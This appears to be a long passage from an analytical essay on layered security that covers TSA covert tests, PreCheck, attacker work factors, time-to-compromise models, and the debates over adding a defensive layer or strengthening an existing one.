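The argument assumes that a passenger's score stays the same between trips and that a thorough search is much better than an ordinary one. Martonosi (2005) modeled the choice in an MIT doctoral thesis, *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, and found that the quality of the underlying screening matters more than the profile. A simple example suggests why. If a thorough search catches half of all attackers, it will miss the other half even when the profile flags every attacker.

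| Ordinary screening catches | Caught if searches are random | Caught if the group has probed the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 31.6% | 30.4% |

Better ordinary screening raises both figures by far more than the difference between them. Martonosi also found that probing can sometimes discourage a terrorist, so a loophole may occasionally lower the chance of a successful attack. A terrorist whom the system flags on a trial flight may conclude that the plan is hopeless.

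The TSA's current version of the idea is PreCheck, which gives lighter screening to travelers it considers low-risk. Stewart and Mueller estimate that PreCheck lowers the checkpoint's disruption rate by nearly 40% for those travelers and raises it by nearly 30% for high-risk passengers, so that the average rate rises from 25% to 30%. By their figures, an attacker whom the TSA mistakenly considers low-risk has only about a 15% chance of being stopped at the checkpoint, and succeeds 8.4% of the time instead of 6.9%.

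RAND argued in 2012 that a program like PreCheck can improve security even if a few attackers get into it, provided the TSA uses the time it saves to screen everyone else better. That condition did not always hold. Roth told Congress that the TSA had let random members of the public into PreCheck lanes without assessing them, and that the extra layers meant to make up for this "were often simply not present." The TSA had also given expedited screening to a felon with several convictions for violent crimes committed as a member of a domestic terrorist group. By late 2015 it had dropped one form of random entry and some of the rules that had let people in.

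### Covert tests at checkpoints

In a covert test, testers try to carry a dummy bomb or a weapon past staff who have not been warned. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report citing officials briefed on the results, found that testers working for the inspector general had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a scanner sounded an alarm, but the officer who then patted down the tester missed the fake device.

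The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General withheld the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results from its public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). But Inspector General John Roth told Congress that the findings were "disappointing and troubling." His auditors had tested whole checkpoints at eight airports of different sizes, and the results were consistent at all of them. Technology, procedures and people had all failed, and some layers were missing entirely.

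If the leaked figures are correct, the checkpoints stopped 4% of the testers. With only 70 attempts, the true rate could be from about 1% to 12%, even if the tests were a fair sample. The measured rate is well below the 30% that Stewart and Mueller assumed and the 75% to 85% that a former TSA chief risk officer estimated in 2011. Yet it hardly changes Stewart and Mueller's overall estimate, because they still find that 90.6% of attempts fail when the checkpoint stops only 5%. Someone who began with the risk officer's figure would need a much larger correction, because a checkpoint that stops 4% of attackers lets through nearly five times as many as one that stops 80%.

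The inspector general tested checkpoints again at 20 airports. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) publicly reports only that the testers found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite an anonymous source who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the rate was 80%, the source said, "You are in the ballpark." This is not good evidence that the failure rate fell from 96% to 80%, because the second figure is a reporter's guess that a source did not reject, and the testers may have carried different items.

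A group that planned an attack for months would probably do at least as well as the covert testers of 2015 and 2017. Roth said that the 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training," and an anonymous source in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* said that the 2017 testers included secretaries. Defenders of the TSA often argue that the testers are unrealistically good. John Pistole, then the agency's head, told Congress in 2013 that its own testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the procedures were, which may be fair to the TSA's internal program. The auditors did have an advantage over real attackers, because they had little to fear if the screeners caught them and so gave an officer watching for nervous behavior less to notice.

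### How the TSA chose and used its own tests

The TSA runs many more tests than the inspector general does. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined two TSA offices that ran them. The Inspection office used the agency's assessment of current threats to help choose its tests. The Security Operations office relied largely on its officials' professional judgment, so the TSA had little assurance that it was testing for the most likely attacks.

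GAO also doubted the results of the second office, Security Operations, which had airport staff and headquarters staff carry out the same tests so that it could compare them. After analyzing about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018, GAO concluded that the office could not ensure reliable results. An earlier GAO review had found the detection rates from a previous TSA program unreliable too. More tests make an estimate more precise but do not correct a bias that the tests share.

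The TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses that tests found. From 2015, Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for repairing them, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none. In some cases, deciding which office was responsible took up to seven months. Bumgardner testified that by June 2019 the TSA had completed one of the eight recommendations from the inspector general's 2017 tests. Earlier tests had shown that checked-baggage screening was no better in 2014 than in 2009, although the agency had spent about $550 million on equipment and training over that period. Reason had called known holes that stay open the worst effect of a poor safety culture.

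In June 2019, the TSA sent GAO evidence that Security Operations would use intelligence and data to choose its test scenarios, and GAO marked that recommendation as implemented.

The latest inspector general's report on checkpoint tests is dated November 1, 2025, and no failure rate from it has become public. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the investigators had serious concerns and questioned whether the TSA had relaxed one of its screening rules that year before its technology was ready. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not discuss it with the auditors. By March 2026, the TSA had not sent the formal response due within 90 days.

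The same month, TSA officers were working without pay because Congress had not funded the department. More than 450 had left, and the absence rate had reached double digits. Stewart and Mueller count document checkers and checkpoint screeners as two layers with separate rates, but both come from the same workforce, so a staff shortage weakens both at once, as the trimmed roster did at the warehouse.

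### What a test failure rate measures

A 96% failure rate applies to one layer, or at most to the machines and people at one checkpoint. It does not mean that 96% of real attacks would succeed, because the testers did not have to evade intelligence agencies or police, overcome fellow passengers, or rely on a real bomb that might fail.

The rate may also be wrong for the multiplication because the auditors came straight from their offices. Real attackers who reach the checkpoint have already passed several other layers, so they may be harder to stop than the average attacker.

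The rate also depends on what the testers carried, so an assessor should ask for a separate rate for each type of item. The public has never seen those rates, and publishing them would show an attacker which item to choose.

A covert test can't measure deterrence. Suppose a hundred people would like to carry a gun onto an aircraft. Ninety leave it at home because they expect a search, ten try, and the checkpoint catches one of the ten. Tests would show a 10% success rate, although the checkpoint has kept 91 of the hundred guns off the aircraft. A real checkpoint might deter fewer people after a news report that 67 of 70 testers got through.

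Nobody knows how large the deterrent effect is. Stewart and Mueller estimated it by the same kind of judgment they used for their other rates, and found that including it raises the total reduction in risk to more than 98%. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had no data on how much any of its measures deterred attackers, or on the effectiveness of air marshals, whose main purpose, according to officials, is deterrence. GAO recommended that the TSA look for ways to measure deterrence, starting with the marshals.

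GAO also found that the TSA had a tool for comparing some combinations of measures, such as different checkpoint equipment, but none for the whole system. Officials said the system was difficult to assess because it changes constantly. TSA officials had first told GAO eight years earlier that the layers' value multiplied, but the agency still could not calculate their combined value.

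## Measuring defenses by the attacker's work and time

The covert airport tests measured how often testers got past a checkpoint, but not how much work and time an attacker needs to succeed. The work and time needed matter most when the attacker is determined, because someone who can keep trying may eventually get past almost any layer. A thief who fails to open a padlock in one evening may be certain to open it within a month, so the padlock's miss rate is of little use unless we know how long the thief has.

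An attacker's chance of success usually rises with effort. A defender can estimate the chance at a given level of effort, as in the storeroom, where $1,000 bought a thief a 20% chance, or the effort needed to reach a given chance. The work factor is the effort, money or skill an attacker needs to defeat a defense. The time to defeat is how long a specified attacker with specified tools needs to get past it, and path analysis uses these times as its delays. The defender then compares these requirements with the attacker's resources and the value of the prize.

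### The rating on a safe

Safes have the best-established ratings of this kind. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, times its testers as they attack a sample safe. The clock measures net working time, so it runs only while a tool is working on the safe, not while the testers rest or change a drill bit.

A TL-15 rating means the safe kept testers out for 15 minutes while they used hand tools, lock picks, drills, grinders and devices that apply pressure. TL-30 extends the time to 30 minutes and also allows power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. TRTL ratings add cutting torches, and TXTL ratings add explosives as well. A safe fails the TL tests if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front.

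A burglar would usually need longer than the rated time, because setting up and resting also take time. But a basic TL rating covers only the door and front, and it doesn't cover torches. A jeweler whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes can therefore rely on a TL-15 safe against a drill at the door, but needs a different rating for protection against a torch or a cut through the back.

*Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?*, a Bellevue University blog post that recommends similar ratings for software, notes that safes must meet requirements both for how they are built and for how long they resist a burglary attempt. Computer security has long had plenty of requirements for how systems are built.

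### Effort in place of time

The idea of a work factor came to computing from physical security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, advised designers to compare the work needed to get around a protection mechanism with a potential attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who types one guess every ten seconds would need 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second.

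Saltzer and Schroeder thought the idea applied only imperfectly to computers. Many protection mechanisms have no list of possibilities to search, and an attacker gets past them by waiting for a hardware failure or finding a programmer's mistake. They considered it very difficult to estimate how long that would take.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to make such estimates possible by borrowing from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by its behavior, such as its average time between failures. At the time, the United States government graded computer systems under the Orange Book standard, mostly by the safeguards their designers had included, so a higher grade did not show that a system would suffer fewer break-ins.

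Time alone is a poor measure of attacks. A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. A programmer who hides a back door in a system does the work before the system is in use. A bribe takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring effort, which combines money, hours, skill and experience, and includes practice on other systems. A system's security could then be expressed as the average effort to the next breach, or as the probability that it withstands an attack of a given effort.

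An owner who wants to predict breaches over the next five years also has to estimate how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Suppose a payroll system takes an average of 200 hours of skilled attack to breach. The owner should expect about one breach a decade if attackers spend 20 hours a year on it, and ten a year if they spend 2,000.

That calculation treats a thousand people who try for an hour each as equal to one person who tries for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues questioned this, because attackers may all try the same few methods and repeat one another's failures. They also noted that a single attacker tries the most promising ideas first, which should make success less likely with each further hour, but also learns about the system from failures, which makes it more likely. If these effects roughly cancel, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays constant,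 as the chance of failure does for many machines that fail at random. Even an attacker with unlimited resources might have some chance of never getting in.

### Experiments with willing attackers

Littlewood and colleagues thought experiments with "tame" attackers could answer some of these questions. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes attempts to measure the attackers' effort and reward in two such experiments.

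Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, then used data from such experiments to describe how an intrusion develops. *Security intrusion process* (1997) reports an experiment in which they invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did. A related article, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), divides the process into three phases. In the learning phase, a breach is unlikely and mostly a matter of luck. In the standard attack phase, attackers use known methods and succeed more often. In the third phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, and they succeed less often again.

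During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed the pattern engineers use for random failures, in which the chance of a breach in the next hour does not depend on how long it has been since the last one. So the two tendencies may cancel, at least until the attackers run out of known methods. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) reported that a team of two students needed about four hours per breach on average, but they were unsure whether that meant four hours for the pair or for each student.

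An average breach time of four hours is very different from a four-hour rating on a safe. In the random pattern, 22% of breaches come within the first hour and 63% come before the average time. A safe's rating is how long the sample held out, so it is a minimum for that test. Responders who take three hours would be in time for a safe that holds for four, but too late for 53% of breaches in the random pattern.

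In a 2000 paper quoted by Bellevue University, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed that "adversary work factor is a quantifiable metric" for comparing information systems. The 2010 blog post *Modeling Behavior of the Cyber Terrorist* summarizes another of their articles, about a red team, a group of professional testers who play the attacker. The team played a terrorist group with up to a few million dollars, access to all the design information and a strong fear of early detection. An attack succeeded only if the team reached its objective without being noticed.

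The team spent most of its time gathering intelligence about the target, and gave up without attacking when the risk was too high. Measuring time only from the first attempt to break in would have missed most of the work. Fear of detection also deterred the team in a way that hours alone do not measure.

### Time to compromise

McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory turned such evidence into a formula for the average time an attacker needs to take over one part of a computer system. They needed it to estimate how much a set of improvements had reduced the risk to an industrial control system.

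The formula covers three situations. An attacker who already has a working exploit for one of the component's known flaws needs one working day, a figure chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" and based partly on the student experiment. An attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit needs 5.8 days for each flaw tried, then the average time between a flaw's announcement and an exploit's release. An attacker with no usable flaw must wait for a new one, which appears about every 30 days.

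The model represents skill by the number of exploits attackers have ready and the share of flaws they can use. To estimate that share, an expert on the team looked at 20 flaws and judged that a novice could exploit three of them. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Skill | Exploits ready | Flaws the attacker can use | Average time if no flaw is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 193 days |
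| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 92 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 46 days |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 21 days |

For an expert, the formula gives an average of 4.0 days against a component with ten known flaws, 4.8 days with five, and 5.6 days with one. Repairing nine of the ten flaws adds less than two days. Repairing the last one adds 15 more days, because the expert must then wait for a new flaw.

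The case study had a similar result. The improvements removed 86% of the flaws in the whole system, but only 42% of those in the component on the attacker's best route. The time needed to take over that component rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill.

*Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (2008) proposed a similar measure that also depends on the attacker's skill. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* identified mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the 2005 formula. The 2005 formula is more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting how many days an attacker would need to compromise it.

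### When work multiplies and when it adds

The time an attacker needs to break one component doesn't determine how the work adds up across layers. Suppose a defense has three layers, and each try has a one in a hundred chance of getting past any given layer, independently of the others.

If an attacker must pass all three layers from the start on every try and learns only the final result, one try in 100 × 100 × 100 succeeds, so the attacker needs a million tries on average. If the attacker instead keeps their progress after passing each layer, each layer takes 100 tries on average, for a total of 300.

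The work of breaking each layer multiplies only if a failure at any layer makes the attacker lose the progress made at the others; otherwise, it adds.

Defenses that take the same number of tries to break on average can differ in how well they stop an attacker who can make only a few. The table shows the chance of success within a given number of tries. The last column is for a single layer that each try has a 1 in 300 chance of breaking, so it also takes 300 tries on average.

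| Tries | Three layers, afresh each time | Three layers, progress kept | One layer, same average work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 7.9% | 28% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 58% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 96% |

With ten tries, an attacker who keeps their progress still has to be lucky three times, so the three layers are about 300 times harder to pass than the single one. With a thousand tries, the three layers are slightly easier to pass. Layers that only add to the attacker's work therefore protect well against someone with a few tries but poorly against someone with many.

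Gashi and colleagues found the same pattern for the motor controller, where forging a reading takes two keys unless the channels share one. They measured effort by the number of keys an attacker tries. Guaranteed success takes only twice as much work with two different keys as with a shared key. But a 20% chance of success takes about three times as much work, and a 2% chance takes ten times as much. Attackers may accept a small chance when the target is valuable, so different keys help most in those cases.

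### How failures help the attacker

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try. But when each layer has a fixed solution, such as a key or a code, every failure rules out one possibility. If a code has 100 possible values, the first guess has a 1% chance of being right. The chance rises to 2% after 50 failures and 10% after 90.

An attacker who never repeats a guess needs about half as many tries on average as one who guesses at random and may repeat. With three codes of 100 possible values each, that average is about 500,000 tries if the attacker learns only whether all three are right, and about 150 if the attacker can confirm each code separately.

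An attacker should finish one layer before starting on the next. Gashi and colleagues showed that when an attacker can search only a small part of the possible keys, splitting the effort among all three channels, rather than working on one at a time, cuts the chance of finding two keys by about a third. After many failures on one channel, the next key tried there is more likely to be right than a first try on another.

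The strategy works only if the attacker can tell when a key is right. In the controller, each message contains a checksum that lets the receiver confirm the message is genuine, and the attacker can use the same checksum to test a key. Gashi and colleagues also warned that finding one key might make the next easier to find, although their calculation assumes it does not.

Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords could sell the list of failed guesses to someone else, who would then need less effort to break in. The system's owner would have suffered no breach and might see no reason for concern, although most of the work would already be done.

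### Limits, silence and resets

A defender who cannot strengthen any of the three layers can still change how the attacker's work adds up.

One defense is to limit tries. If the system shuts out an attacker after ten, the chance of passing all three layers is about 0.01%, even if the attacker keeps their progress between tries. But the limit has to apply to the attacker, not just to the account. Someone with 10,000 stolen accounts and ten tries on each has about a 68% chance of getting through at least once.

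Defenders can also hide which layer refused. A login page that displays "wrong password" lets an attacker confirm that the user name exists, and so find names first and passwords later. Showing the same message for every failure removes that clue. The response time can still reveal which check failed if the computer stops at the first failure, so it should run every check before refusing. The drawback is that honest users don't learn what they got wrong.

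This kind of secrecy is compatible with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice that a design should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. They thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. An attacker may know that there are three checks and what each one does, as long as the result of an attempt does not show which check failed.

The defender can also undo an attacker's progress, for example by changing the codes or closing the intruder's connection. If an attacker makes 100 tries a day and the defender resets all three layers every night, the attacker has a 7.9% chance of success each day and needs about 1,260 tries on average, compared with 300 without resets. If the defender resets the layers after every ten tries, the average rises to about 88,000. Frequent resets therefore recover much of the benefit of multiplication.

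Defenders who reset a system only when they notice an intrusion need evidence of one. Saltzer and Schroeder described mechanisms that record a break-in without preventing it, such as an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can reach the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the owner finds out and can replace a stolen plan with a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that break-ins seldom damage computers physically and that a clever intruder can erase other traces.

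Resetting a defense doesn't undo all of an attacker's progress. A burglar who has learned that the night guard never checks the loading dock still knows it after the owner changes the locks. To remove that advantage, the owner has to change the guard's habits.

### When the measured work is too high

A measured work factor applies to the people who carried out the test attacks. The students in the Chalmers experiment were not professionals, while a criminal group may have more skill, more time and a stronger motive. Real intruders also risk prison, which may make them slower and more careful than volunteers. The red team imitated terrorists based on assumptions about their behavior, and one improvement suggested afterwards was to use verified facts instead. The same caution applies to the hours that testers spend attacking AI safeguards.

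Experiments also work best on weak systems. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. The results are a poor basis for estimating the work needed to breach a system that testers have never broken.

An attacker may also need to do most of the work only once. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some flaws allow many more breaches with little effort after the first. Suppose it takes 300 hours to find a way to open a certain model of door lock and one hour to repeat it. Breaking into the first building takes 301 hours, but breaking into a thousand buildings with the same lock takes 1,300 hours, or 1.3 hours each. If the attacker publishes the method, the next burglar needs only one hour. McQueen and colleagues assumed that a novice has 50 exploits because a website offered 50 that were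 trivial to use. A defender should therefore estimate the time to find a method separately from the time to repeat it, and use the second estimate once anyone might have shared the method.

AI tools have reduced both the work and the time an attack takes. In the automated campaign that Google described in November 2026, a system worked out flaws from published patches and wrote the exploits. That undermines the 2005 formula's allowance of 5.8 days for an exploit to appear. If exploits appeared at once, an expert's average time to compromise a component with no known flaws would fall from 21 days to 15. The effect on unskilled attackers could be much larger. A novice whose AI tool supplied an expert's skill would need 21 days instead of 193 against the same defenses.

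Lowering the cost of each try helps attackers even if the tries are no more likely to succeed. Beinsure's 2026 report of a campaign by AI agents put the cost of some successful break-ins at about $50. Suppose a single try at the three layers once cost $50 of a skilled person's time. Passing all three would have cost $50 million on average if the attacker had to start over after each failure, and $15,000 if the attacker could pass them one at a time. If an agent can make a try for one cent, the averages fall to $10,000 and $3. An attacker who has to start over still needs a million tries on average, but many more attackers can afford them. A limit on the number of tries does not weaken as tries get cheaper, unless the attacker can also get new accounts more cheaply.

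## Deciding whether to add a layer or strengthen one

A defender with money for one improvement can add a new layer or strengthen an existing one. The better choice depends on how many of the attacks that get past the existing layers would also get past the new one. If the layers fail independently, a new layer that misses half of all attacks halves the chance that every layer fails, and a layer that weak is usually cheap. But it adds nothing against an attacker whose method defeats it along with the existing layers.

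### The case for one strong layer

Suppose the owner of a shed has $50 to spend on locks, enough for five $10 padlocks or one $50 lock. Either choice will stop a thief without bolt cutters. A thief with bolt cutters can get through a $10 padlock in ten seconds and the $50 lock in five minutes. The five padlocks together take only 50 seconds, because the same tool works on all of them.

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, makes the same argument about computers. A government's hackers can use flaws that nobody else knows about, so no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep them out. One highly secure layer would be better.

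Extra layers also make a defense harder to understand because more parts interact in more ways, and any of those interactions may contain a mistake that an attacker can use. Johnston (2010), who assessed security weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory, adds in *Layered Security* that a budget spread over many layers may leave each one too poorly funded to work. Johnston also found that managers with many layers have trouble telling where the next dollar would help most.

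### The case for several layers

Relying on a single strong layer is risky because it may be weaker than tests suggest. Suppose tests show that a layer misses one attack in 1,000, but there is a 5% chance that it has an undiscovered flaw that lets every attack through. The overall chance that an attack gets through is then about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. Making the layer ten times better against known attacks reduces this only to 5.0%. Adding a second layer that misses one attack in five, and does not share the flaw, reduces it to 1.0%.

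Extra layers can also raise an alarm while other layers are still delaying the attacker, and they can cover threats that the first layer wasn't designed to stop. Spending more on any one layer usually brings diminishing returns. OscarD gives the example of nuclear warheads, where the thousandth adds far less deterrence than the tenth.

Adding a layer is better when the main doubt is whether the existing layer works at all and the new one would fail for different reasons. Strengthening the existing layer is better when the defender knows of a weakness that the new layer would share, or when one tool or skill defeats every layer the defender can afford.

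The best choice may be to do some of each. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides a budget between extra components and protection for each of them. Suppose a hospital can run on any one of its generators. It has 12 units of money to spend on generators, which cost 2 each, and on protection, which it divides equally among them. A saboteur spreads 6 units of effort equally over all the generators. The chance of destroying each one is the effort directed at it divided by the sum of that effort and its protection.

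| Generators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the saboteur destroys each one | 37.5% | 43% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance that the saboteur destroys them all | 37.5% | 18% | 12.5% | 13% | 24% |

Three generators are best here, even though each is easier to destroy than a single well-protected one. The calculation assumes that the generators share nothing a saboteur could attack instead, such as a fuel tank.

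### Three ways to make layers different

A second layer is worth more if it fails for different reasons from the first. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways designers can pursue this.

Separation keeps layers from sharing causes of failure, for example by giving them different buildings, power supplies or development teams. At best, it makes the layers independent, but layers that face the same attacks rarely are.

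**Forced diversity** makes the layers work differently, for example by requiring two teams to use different algorithms. The designers don't know which weaknesses each layer will have but hope the weaknesses won't coincide.

In **tailored diversity**, designers use knowledge of those weaknesses to choose layers that are each strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

The same arrangement can be effective against one attack and useless against another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. Any one of them can keep the service going. Distance protects them from a shared fire or flood, and an attacker who had to guess a different password for each would have 13 times the work. But if all 13 ran software with the same back door, distance would not protect them from an attacker who used it.

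Layers A and C show how much these differences matter. Layer A, from the earlier examples, misses 5% of type 1 attacks and 55% of type 2, while layer C misses 10% of both. When nine attacks in ten are type 1, both layers miss 10% on average, so a buyer who saw only the averages would think them equally good. The table assumes that layers miss independently within each type.

| Defense | Misses under the old mix | Attacker's best chance |
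|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 55% |
| A and another layer like it | 3.25% | 30.25% |
| C alone | 10% | 10% |
| A and C | 1% | 5.5% |
| A alone, improved to miss 5% of both types | 5% | 5% |
| A and a layer that misses 11% of type 1 and 1% of type 2 | 0.55% | 0.55% |

Under the old mix, two layers like A do better than C alone. But against an attacker who always uses type 2, C alone does three times better than the pair, and it would take four layers like A to beat it. Fixing A's weakness against type 2 protects slightly better than adding C. Tailored diversity, in the last row, does best in both columns.

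The two best layers may not make the best pair. Suppose layer D misses 4% of type 1 and 50% of type 2, for an average of 8.6%. D is better than C on average, but A and D together leave the attacker a 27.5% chance of getting through. The defender also has to weigh each layer's false alarms.

### Why more guards may give less security

Unlike the hospital's generators, people know how many others are doing the same job. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of three ways this could make the sites less secure.

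An added component can create a new way for everything to fail at once. Suppose an airliner can fly on one engine, each engine stops on one flight in 1,000, and each has a two-in-a-million chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. The chance of a crash rises from about five in a million with two engines to six with three and eight with four. A guard who works for the attackers is like the engine fire, because one is enough to let them in. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one is about 2% with two guards and 18% with 20.

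Sagan's next concern was social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to act. His last was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the outcome depends on how strong these effects are, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed that assumption, and the table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

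| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | Over 99% |

Bunn considered the first assumption implausible because many sites employ far more than six guards, and people who have run them evidently do not think that guards become useless at that number.

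Bunn also argued that adding guards can make each one more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 should make little difference to the fight. This argument doesn't address a traitor who can quietly open a door. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a later American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper by Bunn and Sagan, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

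Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a site that hires more guards whenever security seems too low. Because the site's capacity to supervise them is fixed, more infiltrators get in, security falls, and the site hires still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it was built on Sagan's assumptions and cannot show how often sites are in this position. It also suggests expanding vetting and supervision before hiring more guards.

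Other engineers thought the warning went too far. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that the warning overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) found that a redundant component generally does reduce the chance of failure, though by less than independence would imply. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure how guards perform in forces of different sizes. But guards who know testers are watching have little reason to shirk, so the tests would probably underestimate the effect of shirking.

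### Layers as an excuse

Johnston reports seeing security managers decline an inexpensive fix for a simple attack they had watched succeed, because the site had other layers. This happened at least two dozen times, including at nuclear facilities.

If the layers are independent, reducing one layer's miss rate from 50% to 5% cuts the chance of total failure tenfold, however many other layers there are. The fix may still not be worth making if that chance is already tiny, but a manager who relies on that estimate has to know that the layers are independent.

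Johnston adds that layers often do not back one another up. For example, a fence keeps outsiders away, while a tamper-evident seal on a container reveals theft by employees who came in through the gate. Staff may also hesitate to challenge a stranger because they assume another layer will. Johnston draws these warnings from experience and does not count the managers who accepted the fix, so the warnings don't show how common the problem is.

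Johnston saw some uses for layers. They can buy time while a defender studies an unfamiliar problem and discourage attackers who overestimate them, and they may be the only option when every available measure is poor, as with tamper-evident packaging. A commenter on OscarD's essay argued that safety engineers add barriers because even good ones fail, and that this is no reason to accept weak ones. OscarD answered that with a limited budget, money for another layer has to be taken from something else.

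### Spending against an attacker who sees the defense

Economists and political scientists have modeled how to divide a limited budget against an attacker who sees the defenses before choosing a target. In *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a defender protects two sites without knowing which one the attacker values more. The attacker picks the site where the chance of success multiplied by the site's value to the attacker is higher. The sites can stand for two kinds of attack on one place, so the results apply to layers too.

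A site can be too secure if protecting it diverts attacks to a more valuable one. Suppose a saboteur would get equal publicity from attacking a company's warehouse, which would cost the company $1 million, or its data center, which would cost $10 million. An attack has a 30% chance of success at the warehouse and 20% at the data center, so the saboteur chooses the warehouse, and the expected loss is $300,000. If the company cuts the chance of success at the warehouse to 10%, the saboteur attacks the data center instead, and the expected loss rises to $2 million. The company would have done better to strengthen the warehouse only until the chance of success there was just above 20%, or to strengthen the data center first.

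Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied the same kind of problem and found that the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible and has no need to randomize. Putting air marshals on unannounced flights can still make sense because a marshal can't usefully be divided among flights, whereas the protection in Powell's model can be divided among targets.

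In the earlier example of the harbor and the tunnel, all the guards together cut an attack's chance of success to 10% at one place, and half the guards cut it to 50% at each. If the government tosses a coin and secretly sends all the guards to one place, an attacker who cannot see them has a 55% chance, so dividing them is slightly better. But if half the guards cut the chance only to 70%, randomizing is better, as long as the result stays secret. An air marshal is an extreme case, because one marshal cannot be divided between two flights.

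Bier found that a defender who has spent well should generally announce its defenses, since an attacker who knows that the most valuable targets are protected may choose a less damaging one or give up. But some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge, and an attacker who doesn't know what is valuable may learn it from the defenses. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) adds that extra spending on a weak site may reveal its weakness. Unless weak sites are easier to improve than strong ones, the defender generally does best to spend as if it had no such secret.

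### Displacement and deterrence

Defenses can push an attack to another target (displacement) or prevent it altogether (deterrence), and people inside a well-defended building can't tell which happened. A plan for Los Angeles International Airport would have moved passenger drop-off to a new center about two miles from the terminals. Schell, Chow and Grammich (2003), in *Designing Airports for Security*, expected the center to become the likely place for a small car bomb if people came to see it as the airport. The plan could still limit casualties by keeping cars farther from the crowds, but an assessor who counted only attacks at the terminals would have overstated the benefit.

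Bier showed that displacement also tends to make separate owners spend too much on defense, because each gains from sending the attacker to a neighbor. A single owner of all the sites would count the neighbor's loss too. An insurer that covers many buildings has a similar incentive to count losses across sites, and could discourage measures that only move the risk.

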